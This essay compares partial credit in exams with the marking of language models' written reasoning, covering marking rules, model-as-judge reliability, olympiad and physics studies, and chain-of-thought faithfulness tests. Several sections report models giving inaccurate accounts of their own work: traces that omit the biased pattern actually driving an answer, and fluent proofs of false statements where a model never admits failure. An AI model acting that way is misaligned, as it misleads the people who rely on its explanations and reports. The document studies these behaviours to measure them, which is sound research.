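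Under its *General Regulations* (2025), the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants a whole-number score out of seven on each of six problems. Each problem has its own marking scheme, which specifies what earns each point. A jury of the national team leaders approves these schemes before the contest.

### Marking the pen problem

We can mark the four answers to the pen problem in the same way. The shop bought 17 boxes of 24 pens and sold 139, so 269 were left. An answer gets one mark for multiplying 17 by 24, one for getting 408, one for subtracting 139 from its product, and a follow-through mark for doing that subtraction correctly, even if the product was wrong.

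| Answer | Working | Multiplies | Gets 408 | Subtracts | Correct result from its working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 24 = 398, 398 − 139 = 259 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 17 × 24 = 418, 418 − 139 = 269 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 24 + 17 = 41, 139 − 41 = 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 259 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answer A gets three marks even though its final answer is wrong. Answer B gets two, but a marker who looked only at its final answer, which is right, would have given it four. AQA tells markers to give pupils the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether they used an incorrect method, but this doesn't apply to Answer B because both mistakes are on the page.

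Answer C contains a correct subtraction, but it has no product to subtract from, so it can't get either of the last two marks. Answer D gives the same number as Answer A but gets no marks for it. An examiner who had noticed that miscalculating 17 × 4 as 58 gives 259 could have made that number a special case, like the £7.50 scarf. If Answer D had been "269", it would have got four marks under AQA's rule and none under SQA's.

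### Ninety out of a hundred with every answer wrong

Partial credit can give a high mark to a student who gets every answer wrong. In *From Discrete (Crisp) to Continuous (Fuzzy)*, Servin, Kosheleva and Kreinovich describe a test of ten problems, each with ten steps worth one point each. A student who makes one small mistake in every problem gets nine points on each, for a total of 90 out of 100. That usually earns an A, although all ten answers are wrong. They point out that someone who got ten out of ten calculations wrong at work would probably lose the job.

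Servin and colleagues propose making each problem worth 8.5 points, with a bonus of 1.5 for a completely correct answer. The student with ten near misses then gets at most 85, which is a B. They base the 1.5 on a rule of thumb from psychology that people sort things into about seven categories, which would make one-seventh roughly the smallest difference an average person notices. That is weak support for the exact figure, but any bonus of more than one point would keep this student below 90. The IMO also rewards complete solutions. A contestant who wins no medal gets an honourable mention for scoring the full seven points on at least one problem, but not for any number of partial solutions.

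*In Engineering Classes, How to Assign Partial Credit*, by Lorkowski, Kreinovich and Kosheleva, has an earlier version of the puzzle. It compares this student with one who solves nine problems completely and never starts the tenth. Both get 90. Lorkowski and colleagues accept that the grade may be a good measure of the first student's intellectual ability, but they think the second student would be far more useful to an engineering company.

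They then work out what the missing steps would cost. Suppose that a colleague can supply any given missing step with probability *p*, and that if even one step has no such colleague, the company must hire a consultant, who costs much more. For a student who completes *k* of the *n* steps in a long problem, the fair share of the marks is then roughly

*p*ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If *p* is 0.5, the student who misses one step in each problem gets about 50 out of 100, and the student who completes nine problems gets about 90. If nobody can help, *p* is 0 and the first student gets 0. In a company so large that help is always available, the full version of the formula gives the usual marks, in proportion to the steps completed. Lorkowski and colleagues suggest that each student's transcript show several marks, each for a different company size.

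How much credit nearly correct work deserves therefore depends on who will use it. An engineer who checks every line can repair Answer A in a few seconds, but a nurse who asks a model for a drug dose may have no use for one that is nearly correct.

### From students to models

The argument from partial credit to reasoning in language models runs roughly as follows:

1. When a student writes sound steps but gets a wrong answer, we credit the student with reasoning on the strength of those steps.
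2. Language models also sometimes write sound steps and get a wrong answer.
3. So we should credit those models with reasoning too.

The first premise is roughly true of teachers, but mark schemes assume less. AQA gives method marks for a correct method, and a marker can award them without judging what the pupil was thinking. The second premise is true, and Claude's reply to the geometry problem from Berenson's daughter is a real example.

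Exams are meant to let teachers and employers draw conclusions about the pupil. Mislevy, in *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment*, describes assessment as reasoning from what students do in a few particular circumstances to what they know or can do more broadly. Testing experts think this inference needs evidence, even for people. Under AERA's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional bodies publish together, developers of a test of mathematical reasoning should find out whether test-takers are reasoning about the material or following a routine that works only on those questions.

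So the argument also needs the premise that sound steps are about as good evidence of reasoning in a model as in a student. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to taking this kind of premise for granted. A heart rate monitor on a robot's arm may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had died. Test developers similarly design and calibrate their tests for a particular human population.

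Before comparing two groups by their scores, Sühr and colleagues say, we need to know that the test has a property called measurement invariance. Let X be the score, ξ the trait that the test should measure, and g the group. The requirement is that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y of the trait, where F describes how likely the different scores are. In other words, two test takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chances of each score, whichever group they come from. Method marks would fail this requirement if a model that understood multiplication no better than a weak pupil still tended to get more of them. The worked example that Sühr and colleagues give is a personality questionnaire, so it isn't evidence that method marks do fail. But it does put the burden on whoever wants to treat a model's marks like a pupil's.

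For students, partial credit is a reasonable guide to reasoning because examiners can usually assume that:

- what the student writes is the work itself, or a record of it;
- a student is unlikely to write a correct step without understanding it;
- different markers would give the same marks;
- somebody could question the student afterwards.

### Is the writing the work?

When a pupil does long multiplication on paper, the written working is part of the calculation. The pupil writes down the partial products because they are hard to remember, then adds them up from the page. But pupils can copy their working from a neighbour, or find the answer another way and invent working to go with it. Exam rules are meant to prevent this. IMO contestants must work independently, without books, calculators or communication devices. When an SQA question asks candidates to show that a given result is true,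 markers normally can't give the last mark as follow-through, presumably because candidates already know what they should end up with.

A student's written working is still an imperfect guide to what the student did. Ercikan, Guo and Por treat the process people use to answer test questions as something to assess alongside their solutions, and discuss how digital tests can capture data about it. But according to Zumbo, Maddox and Care, assessment researchers don't agree on what such data are.

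A model can use the lines of its trace in the same way, but it may not. It might have output 259 whatever steps it wrote first, just as a pupil might already have copied the answer from a neighbour. A marker would see the same page either way. To find out, researchers change a step and check whether the answer changes. Marking is even less informative when the marker sees only an edited version of the trace.

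### Could a correct step come without understanding?

Students memorise methods as well as answers. A pupil who has practised dozens of problems about boxes may start by multiplying without knowing why. Examiners can make memorised methods less useful by setting unfamiliar questions. Problems proposed for the IMO should be new and must not have appeared in any other competition. A team leader who realises that the team already knows a shortlisted problem has to tell the jury.

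Language models have trained on many worked solutions, so an ordinary correct step from a model is much weaker evidence of understanding than the same step from a pupil. Suppose that 95% of pupils who understand the pen problem start by writing 17 × 24, and that only 10% of the others do. A pupil who understands is then 9.5 times as likely to write that step. A model that understood the problem might also write it 95% of the time, but a model that had only learned how such solutions usually begin might write it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.2, so the same method mark would be very weak evidence that the model understood. These figures are invented, and the ratio could be much higher for an unfamiliar problem. Sühr and colleagues also mention contamination, where test material has ended up in a model's training data. The model may then have already seen the solution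 that the marker is looking for.

Follow-through marks are harder to get this way. A textbook solution to the pen problem would contain 408 − 139, not 398 − 139. If a model writes 398 by mistake and then correctly gets 259, it can't simply be reproducing the textbook solution. It must have subtracted from its own wrong number, or made the same mistake internally. It may have recalled the result of that subtraction, but pupils also rely on remembered sums when they reason. Answer A's last mark is therefore better evidence of reasoning than its first, though both are worth one mark. It is still limited evidence, because a model could subtract correctly without knowing why the problem calls for subtraction.

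*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation of why exams work on people. People misunderstand things in a fairly small number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

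Their formal version starts with an interpretation of a concept, which is a function *f* that labels each possible example as valid or invalid. Call the correct interpretation *f*\*, and let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that only *f*\*, out of everything in F_h, gets entirely right. A person who passes has therefore understood the concept. But a model might have an interpretation outside F_h that also gets those questions right and is wrong about others. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone is a valid test of models if the set of interpretations that models might have is the same as F_h. (It would be enough for the models' set to contain nothing outside F_h.)

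In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they had to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. When they had to judge whether an example fitted such a concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when completing a poem, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme.

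This is good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether the model could use the concept, but weaker evidence that people are different. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also apply it, but many pupils can define a metaphor and still mistake a simile for one. A definition is also much easier to memorise than a calculation with several steps, so the result may not apply to method marks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

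### Markers and follow-up questions

Human exam markers agree as well as they do because exam boards work hard at it. AQA's markers practise on real scripts, discuss answers that the scheme doesn't cover, and refer unusual ones to a lead examiner. Where teachers mark their own students' work, the exam board checks a sample and adjusts marks that are too strict or too generous, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a British government guide. At the IMO, a team's leaders and the official coordinators assess each solution independently. If they can't agree on a score, the dispute can go to the jury.

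This assumption carries over to models more easily than the others, because it is about the markers and the scheme. Two markers who followed the scheme for the pen problem would both give Answer A three marks, whether a pupil or a model had written it. Long traces, like those GPT-5.4 wrote for Jiang and Zhai's largest ordering problems, are likely to be harder to mark than the three short calculations in the scarf question. Researchers have measured how well markers of model output agree.

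People who mark written exams don't usually question the candidates. Even at the IMO, the team leaders discuss the score with the coordinators on the contestant's behalf. But a teacher who suspects that a pupil copied an answer can ask about it the next day, and some exams include follow-up questions. Kreinovich remembers oral finals at St Petersburg University in which students drew a card with three questions. Answering all three guaranteed a B, but an A required them to answer whatever else the examiners asked. A student could have memorised answers to the questions on the card, but would have found it much harder to prepare for the follow-up questions.

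We also tend to know more about students than their score on one exam. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) points out that doctors take their board exams at the end of medical school, so the people who pass have usually had a lot of other training. A model can pass the same exam without that training, and *Evaluation Framework* warns that passing doesn't generally mean the model has the abilities of a person who passes.

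In some ways a model is easier to question than a student. A tester can give it a thousand versions of the pen problem, each in a new conversation so that the model doesn't learn from earlier attempts. Asking the model why it wrote 398 is less useful, because its explanation may be unrelated to what happened in the network. Students also invent reasons after the fact, but they may remember doing the sum. A tester who wants to know whether a model can multiply will generally learn more by giving it another multiplication.

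### How much was done, and whether it was reasoning

People use partial credit to judge both how much of a task a student completed and whether the student did it by reasoning. Under exam conditions, one mark is often a decent measure of both, because the steps are usually the student's own and are fairly hard to produce without understanding.

But a pupil who copies a perfect solution hands in a finished task without having reasoned about it. A pupil who works through the whole problem in their head, makes one slip and writes only "259" may have reasoned throughout and gets no marks. Answer C also gets no marks, but whoever wrote it may have been following a rule, such as "add the first two numbers and take the result from the third". Under a definition like Broome's, that is reasoning with a bad rule.

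The bonus that Servin and colleagues propose affects only how we count unfinished work. The student in their example makes the same ten mistakes and shows the same ninety correct steps whether the total is 90 or 85, so neither mark is better evidence that the student reasoned. AERA's *Standards* allow that a test may measure only whether people solve the problem, and for that purpose nobody needs to know how they solved it.

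The analogy with students works well for measuring how much of a task a model completed. Answer A chooses the right two operations and carries out one of them correctly, whoever or whatever wrote it, so its wrong final answer doesn't make all its working worthless. But the analogy doesn't establish that the model reasoned. The model's steps deserve the same credit for reasoning as a pupil's if they produced its answer and it couldn't simply have recalled them. Examiners can usually assume both conditions hold for a pupil in an exam hall, but for a model somebody has to test them.

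## Marking a model's written steps

Examiners can mark a student's working because they have decided beforehand what earns a mark. Anyone who marks a language model's steps has to do the same, and researchers have chosen very different criteria. As a result, one study can find no cases of sound reasoning with a wrong answer, while another treats them as common enough to need their own category.

### Rules for marking steps

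Some early interest in marking steps came from people who wanted to train models, not to find out whether the models reasoned. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues reported that labels on individual steps were a better training signal than labels on final answers alone.

A marker can look for the first false step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed version of this rule for physics solutions with numbered steps. The error is the earliest step that makes a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier steps. It counts even if the model corrects it later or never uses it. A gap doesn't count, so a model may skip a derivation or make a plausible claim without supporting it. Suppose a body falls from height R, but step 2 gives the height as 2R, and a separate mistake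 in step 7 determines the final answer. The marker has to choose step 2. Yeadon and colleagues preferred this rule because deciding which mistake caused the final answer takes a further, less reliable judgement.

A rubric instead gives points for completing particular parts of an argument. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) used seven-point rubrics, like those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, for 435 proofs by three models. One problem, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial must have a root that isn't a real number. A solution gets one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for showing that two related polynomials must both lack the same power of x. It gets two more for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two neighbouring powers,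 and two for proving that such a polynomial can't have roots that are all real and all different. If the last proof is flawed, the total can't exceed five. Working through specific examples or merely stating a theorem earns nothing.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these rubrics from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. The experts who marked the proofs could also credit valid approaches that the rubric didn't mention.

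In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked judges only whether each proof as a whole was correct. The 13 judges had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. In four weeks they judged 5,062 proofs by six models.

Few research groups can find 13 such people, so many use a second language model as the marker. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), several models read a trace independently. Each lists the defects it finds, with the step number, a quotation and a severity from "neutral" to "fatal". The models then debate their findings until they agree or stop making progress. Another model moderates the debate without seeing the problem or the trace, because a moderator that had assessed the trace itself might favour the models that reached the same assessment.

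### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, reasoning models were doing very well in mathematics contests that check only the final answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, which require full proofs. The best model available before the contest scored just under 5%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the MathArena project for testing models on mathematics.

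A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. The problems were different, and six are too few to rank models precisely, but easier problems are very unlikely to explain such a large rise. Anyone who had concluded from *Proof or Bluff?* that language models can't write olympiad proofs would have been wrong within about a year.

Models with similar final-answer scores can differ greatly in how well they write proofs. GPT-5.4 scored 82.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MathArena's final-answer problems, but they scored 95.2% and 47.0% on the 2026 USAMO proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had already found a similar difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which got about equally many final answers right. When a correct answer also needed a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

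### 237 physics solutions

Unlike Olympiad proof problems, most questions people ask models call for an answer as well as an argument. Yeadon and colleagues chose physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions at the limit of what current models can do. They kept questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer, so that guessing would rarely work. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 of these in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. The researchers didn't plant any errors, because planted errors may not resemble the ones models make.

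Physicists marked 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 marked all 237, and GPT-5.5 marked them too and argued against Claude's verdicts. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing whether a person or a model had proposed each label. These were the results:

| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | 83 |

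About 16% of the right answers (24 of 154) came with a false step. Most of these errors had little effect, so the figure does not show that models often reach right answers by bad reasoning.

In eight of the 24 traces, the model made the false claim while trying out an idea, or corrected it before reaching its conclusion. In one quantum physics problem, for example, the model first gave a quantity's value as one, then calculated the true value several steps later and used that instead. Seven more traces contained a false remark about something outside the question. In one of these, the model correctly calculated the amplitude of a wave that had passed through a slab but misdescribed other features of the wave.

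Another seven contained a mistake in arithmetic or algebra that did not change the result. In one, the same wrong factor appeared in both halves of a calculation and cancelled when the model multiplied them.

Only two of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. Part of one question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin moves up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model said "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass. In the other case, the model had to count how many values in a set were below 14. It wrongly argued that the non-zero values came in identical pairs. Two of them were actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

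About 99% of the right answers on these questions (152 of 154) came with a written argument that supported them. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the people and models who set the labels knew the right answers, which could have made subtle errors in right-answer traces easier to miss. The lead author also had to decide where the first error was in 16 of the 24 traces.

### Markers who know the answer

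Yeadon and colleagues then had eight models look for the first false step in the same traces. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the eight, had written a third of the traces, but the researchers found no clear difference in how well it caught errors in its own. They gave the models the problem and the solution, and sometimes also the right answer. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty traces it flags and the share of clean traces it passes. A model that guesses gets about 0.5.

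Knowing the answer raised the markers' average from 0.637 to 0.796, but it mainly helped them recognise wrong answers. On the 83 traces with a wrong answer, the share they flagged rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by 0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), so there is no evidence that knowing the answer helped on these traces, and it may have made the markers worse. A program that flagged every trace with a wrong final answer, without reading the steps, would have caught all 83 wrong answers and missed all 24 traces with a right answer and a false step, yet its balanced accuracy would have been 0.888.

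In one experiment, the researchers gave seven of the markers a false answer and said it was known to be correct. For 82 of the traces that ended in a wrong answer, the researchers supplied that same wrong answer. The share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a marker given no answer had found the exact faulty step. The same marker passed the trace in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, and in two when given the true answer.

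False answers also led the markers to flag errors that weren't there. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer alongside 50 error-free solutions, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the marker flagged a step in the middle of the solution instead of just the mismatched conclusion.

Yeadon and colleagues accept that it can be rational for a marker to rely on an answer it has good reason to trust. But of the 99 questions they examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

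A second model can be used to check whether a model's wrong answer came from bad reasoning. If the second model is told that the answer is wrong, it will very probably report a bad step, and that report may add little evidence beyond the wrong answer itself. Its verdict is more informative if it marks the steps without being told the answer.

### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer

All 83 wrong answers in the physics study came from solutions with at least one false step. This follows almost directly from the marking rule, so it is weak evidence that a wrong answer always means unsound reasoning. Each solution ended with a numbered step that gave the final answer. If that answer was wrong, the step contained a false claim about the problem and so counted as false.

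*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* used a rule that allows for sound reasoning with a wrong answer. One model attempted puzzles from ConceptARC, in which the solver sees a few examples of how a grid of coloured squares changes and has to apply the same change to a new grid. A second model read only the trace and scored how well the solver had understood the underlying concept, whether or not its final grid was right. The solver attempted each of 160 puzzles three times, and 38% of the 480 evaluations found either a right answer with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer with sound understanding. In the second case, a solver might work out that it has to reflect a shape but put one square in the wrong place.

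The 38% combines both kinds of mismatch, so it doesn't measure how often a wrong answer followed sound understanding. It also depends on a second model's judgement. If that model wrongly credits a solver with understanding the concept, it can report a mismatch that isn't there.

The pen problem shows how the two rules differ. Answer A got the product wrong but did the rest correctly, while Answer C added where it should have multiplied. A hypothetical Answer E writes "17 × 24 = 398", checks the product, corrects it to 408 and gets 269.

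| Answer | Final answer | First false step | Does the working show understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | The product, 398 | Yes |
| C | Wrong | The claim that 98 pens are left | No |
| E | Right | The product, 398 | Yes |

All three answers are faulty under the first-false-step rule. A marker looking for understanding would separate A from C and count A as sound reasoning with a wrong answer. The first-false-step rule works well for anyone who needs to rely on every line. It is much less useful for finding out whether a system reasoned at all, because if reasoning is defined as a process, someone who makes a mistake while following a rule is still reasoning.

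Marks for severity fall between these rules. Wang and colleagues had a jury of four models read 1,920 traces by Nvidia's nemotron-3-super on the 2026 AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number. The model got 80% of the answers right. These are the jury's findings:

| | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Number of traces | 1,536 | 384 |
| Average defects per trace | 0.99 | 4.86 |
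| Average fatal defects per trace | 0.17 | 2.31 |
| Traces with a defect more serious than "neutral" | 505 | 372 |

A wrong answer was therefore good evidence that the written reasoning was worse. Fatal defects were about 14 times as common in wrong-answer traces as in right-answer ones. But the jury found at least a minor defect in a third of the right-answer traces, so a flaw in the steps by no means guaranteed a wrong answer.

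Wang and colleagues warn that these are the jury's opinions, not established facts. The jury certainly missed some errors, because it found nothing worse than neutral in 12 wrong-answer traces, and a wrong answer must contain a mistake somewhere, even if only in the last line. The traces were also much longer, averaging about 154 steps, compared with medians of 10 to 12.5 for the faulty physics solutions. A longer trace has more room for false starts, so the difference between the jury's one in three and the physicists' 16% doesn't show that one model reasons worse than another.

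### How far markers agree

Before the main physics study, six people independently marked 18 traces as a trial. Pairs of markers agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the trace contained an error. They chose the same first faulty step only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step counts as agreement. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models also chose the same step only about half the time when both thought there was an error. We can therefore trust a report that a trace contains an error more than a report of where the first error is.

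People also agree fairly well about whole proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges mark about a tenth of their proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904.

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate could be higher, because a judge is likely to miss a subtle error that the other missed, and the formula doesn't account for shared mistakes.

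When the experts working with Ma and colleagues marked the same proof out of seven, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used a stricter measure called quadratic weighted kappa. Let O be the share of solutions to which one marker gives *i* points and the other gives *j*, and let E be the share we would expect if their marks were unrelated. Each disagreement has a weight *w* = (*i* − *j*)²/49, so a difference of one point counts for 1/49 and a difference of seven counts for 1. Then

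κ = 1 − Σ*w*O / Σ*w*E,

where the sums run over all pairs of marks. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. Experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. No tested model reached 0.70 with the experts when given a reference solution and a full rubric, and none exceeded 0.53 when given neither.

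This need not conflict with the finding of Dekoninck and colleagues that GPT-5 judged 89.3% of proofs correctly, close to the rate at which human judges agreed. GPT-5 only had to say whether a proof was correct, whereas these models had to decide how many points to deduct for a carefully planted error. A model could recognise a bad proof without knowing whether it deserves two points or five.

Models often give proofs too many points when they lack a rubric. In the study by Ma and colleagues, o3 marked proofs an average of 0.92 points out of seven too high when it had only the problem and the proof, and the older GPT-4o marked them 2.6 points too high. When o3 also had a reference solution and a rubric, its average excess fell to almost zero, though its individual marks were still off by nearly a point on average.

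The choice of marker can also change a model's score. On the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, Claude itself gave them 58.9%, and GPT-5.4 gave them 47.0%. The final mark after human review was also 47.0%, which suggests that GPT-5.4 marked accurately. The match would be stronger evidence if people had marked the proofs first, without seeing the models' marks, instead of reviewing them afterwards.

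We also can't rely on models to recognise their own mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3's judgements were right for 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate when judging their own proofs.

Several markers together do better than one, but not when they simply vote. When Wang and colleagues counted a step as faulty only if most jurors named it, the juries missed between 37% and 62% of the faulty steps, because the jurors rarely picked exactly the same ones. Having the jurors debate worked much better. Some evidence suggests that the jury's explanations were also useful. When nemotron-3-super retried the problems behind its flagged traces, it got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty and 76.2% when also told what was wrong with them. Some of that gain may have come from explanations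 that revealed the right approach.

### Proofs that only look right

Models rarely write with the hesitation that people often take as a sign of doubt. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. The model wrote that it couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of them, and all but five of those were o3's. The rest were written as proofs, so a marker had to find the mistake in an argument that might read well.

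MathArena tests this tendency by altering results from recent research papers so that they are false, then asking models to prove them. A model passes if it writes that the statement is false or that it can't find a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Since the statements are false, every claimed proof must contain an error, however fluent it is.

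A marker that looks only at how an argument is put together can't catch such errors. In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) trained a small model to label each sentence of a trace as, for example, a claim, a piece of evidence or a link between the two. A trace scores well if its sentences have these roles and come in a sensible order, such as evidence and then a claim, whether or not they are true. Across seven models and 39 sets of questions, the score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, so well-organised traces and right answers tend to go together. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical trace scores on AIME problems (0.581 and 0.582), although DeepSeek-R1 got 92% of them right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 32%.

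Kim and Yang's score also penalises some kinds of hesitation, such as stopping to monitor progress and then qualifying a statement. They found that a lot of hesitation tended to go with wrong answers. In a particular trace, though, hesitation may lead the model to correct itself, as in Answer E, where the model checks its product.

Abandoned attempts cause similar trouble for human markers. In their discussions, the markers in the physics trial disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues settled on a compromise in which a model may propose an approach, test it and drop it without penalty, but a false claim along the way still counts as an error. Under this rule, a model that explores openly and corrects itself can get a worse mark than one that writes down only its successful attempt. A raw trace includes all of the model's rough work, whereas people taking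 exams can usually cross theirs out.

Some markers fail because they can't solve the problem themselves. Ospanov and colleagues say marking without a reference solution is so hard because the marker has to find a correct solution as well as judge the one it is given. In the physics study, three of the eight model markers did little better than chance without the answer. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, flagged 94.5% of all traces. It caught nearly every error but also flagged nearly every clean solution, so we learn almost nothing about the reasoning when a marker like this reports an error.

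A reference solution doesn't always fix this, because a marker still has to understand an argument to say where it fails. Having one changed GPT-5's accuracy at marking whole proofs from 89.3% to 89.0%, and none of the eight models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested gained as much as five percentage points. Ospanov and colleagues found that some smaller models agreed less with experts when they had a reference solution and rubric, often because they couldn't follow the solution.

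### The written argument and the answer

Even a perfect marker would judge only what the model wrote. In the violin question, the model may have guessed "down" and then invented a reason. Or it may have used the fact that added mass lowers a frequency to get the right answer, but explained it badly. The marker reads the same sentence in both cases and gives it the same mark.

The 130 clean solutions leave the same question open, since a model may have recalled an answer and then written a correct derivation of it. Similarly, o3's invalid proofs may be poor write-ups of better reasoning that the judges never saw. Marking can establish that the written argument supports the answer, but not that the model used that argument to reach it.

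## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the final answer. A correct trace is therefore unfaithful if the model simply recalled the answer. A trace can also be faithful when it contains an error, as Answer A's is if the model got 259 by subtracting 139 from its wrong product.

A model's written steps may not have produced its answer, even though they come first. The network processes the whole question before it writes the first step, so it may already have computed an answer by then. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a reward for the final answer alone is the same whether or not the answer depended on the steps.

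### Changing a step in Answer A

Answer A reads "17 × 24 = 398", then "398 − 139 = 259". To test whether the model used its product, we can replace 398 with 508, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. Researchers call this kind of deliberate change an intervention.

| The model continues with | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 369 | It subtracted 139 from the altered product, so it used the step |
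| 259 | The answer didn't depend on the written product |
| 269, without comment | It got the right answer some other way |
| A remark that the product should be 408, then 269 | It used the step, but checked it and rejected it |

We need to run the test several times, because the software usually picks tokens at random. We should also give the model its own 398 back several times. If it then writes 259 only half the time, a different answer after the change is weak evidence that the change caused it. Even a clear result shows only what the model does with a number we supplied. We can reasonably assume, but not be certain, that the model treated its own 398 the same way.

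If the model writes 369, its original answer of 259 probably came from its own faulty step. In that case, the wrong answer is evidence that the model reasoned, at least about the subtraction, though it may have guessed the 398.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a real model. The model was working out what share of an imaginary population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. It correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace, and the model concluded that the answer was 6%. Since 6% wasn't one of the options, the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. Someone who saw only the final answer might have taken it for a wild guess, but the model chose it after correctly multiplying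 30% by 20%.

Wrong answers usually agree with the traces before them. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions about history, government and general facts. They removed the final answer from each trace and had another model judge which option the remaining text supported. When a model answered wrongly in English, its trace failed to support that answer only 3% to 13% of the time, though the figure reached 28% in Korean. These rates are rough, because the judging model chose the same option as people in only 62.5% of 24 test cases. Agreement doesn't show that the trace produced the answer, so we still need interventions to test that.

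### Biased prompts, shortened traces and rows of dots

Miles Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of unfaithful traces in 2023. They biased the worked examples in the prompt towards a particular answer, for instance by making the first option correct every time. Models often followed the pattern on a new question, but their traces contained some other reason for the choice and no mention of the pattern.

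Lanham and colleagues studied how much models use their traces when nobody is trying to mislead them. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged four sentences. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In a separate test, they inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue from there.

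The results varied widely between subjects. On algebra word problems, the model's answer with the full trace differed from its answer with no trace more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of science questions. The subjects ranked in almost the same order by how often inserting mistakes into the trace changed the answer. The most likely explanation is that the model relied on its trace when it needed one. It got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without a trace, but its score on the algebra problems rose from 28% to 43% when it could write one.

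A trace can also affect answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet these answers were the second most sensitive to changes in the trace. Some of the model's wrong answers to these questions presumably came from its written steps.

Larger models used their traces less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models more often gave the same answer with and without a trace when they were larger or the sums were easier. Larger models may be able to do more of the work inside the network, so using their traces less doesn't necessarily make them less honest. A current model probably doesn't need to write anything down to multiply 17 by 24, so it could ignore our 508 and still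 have done the multiplication.

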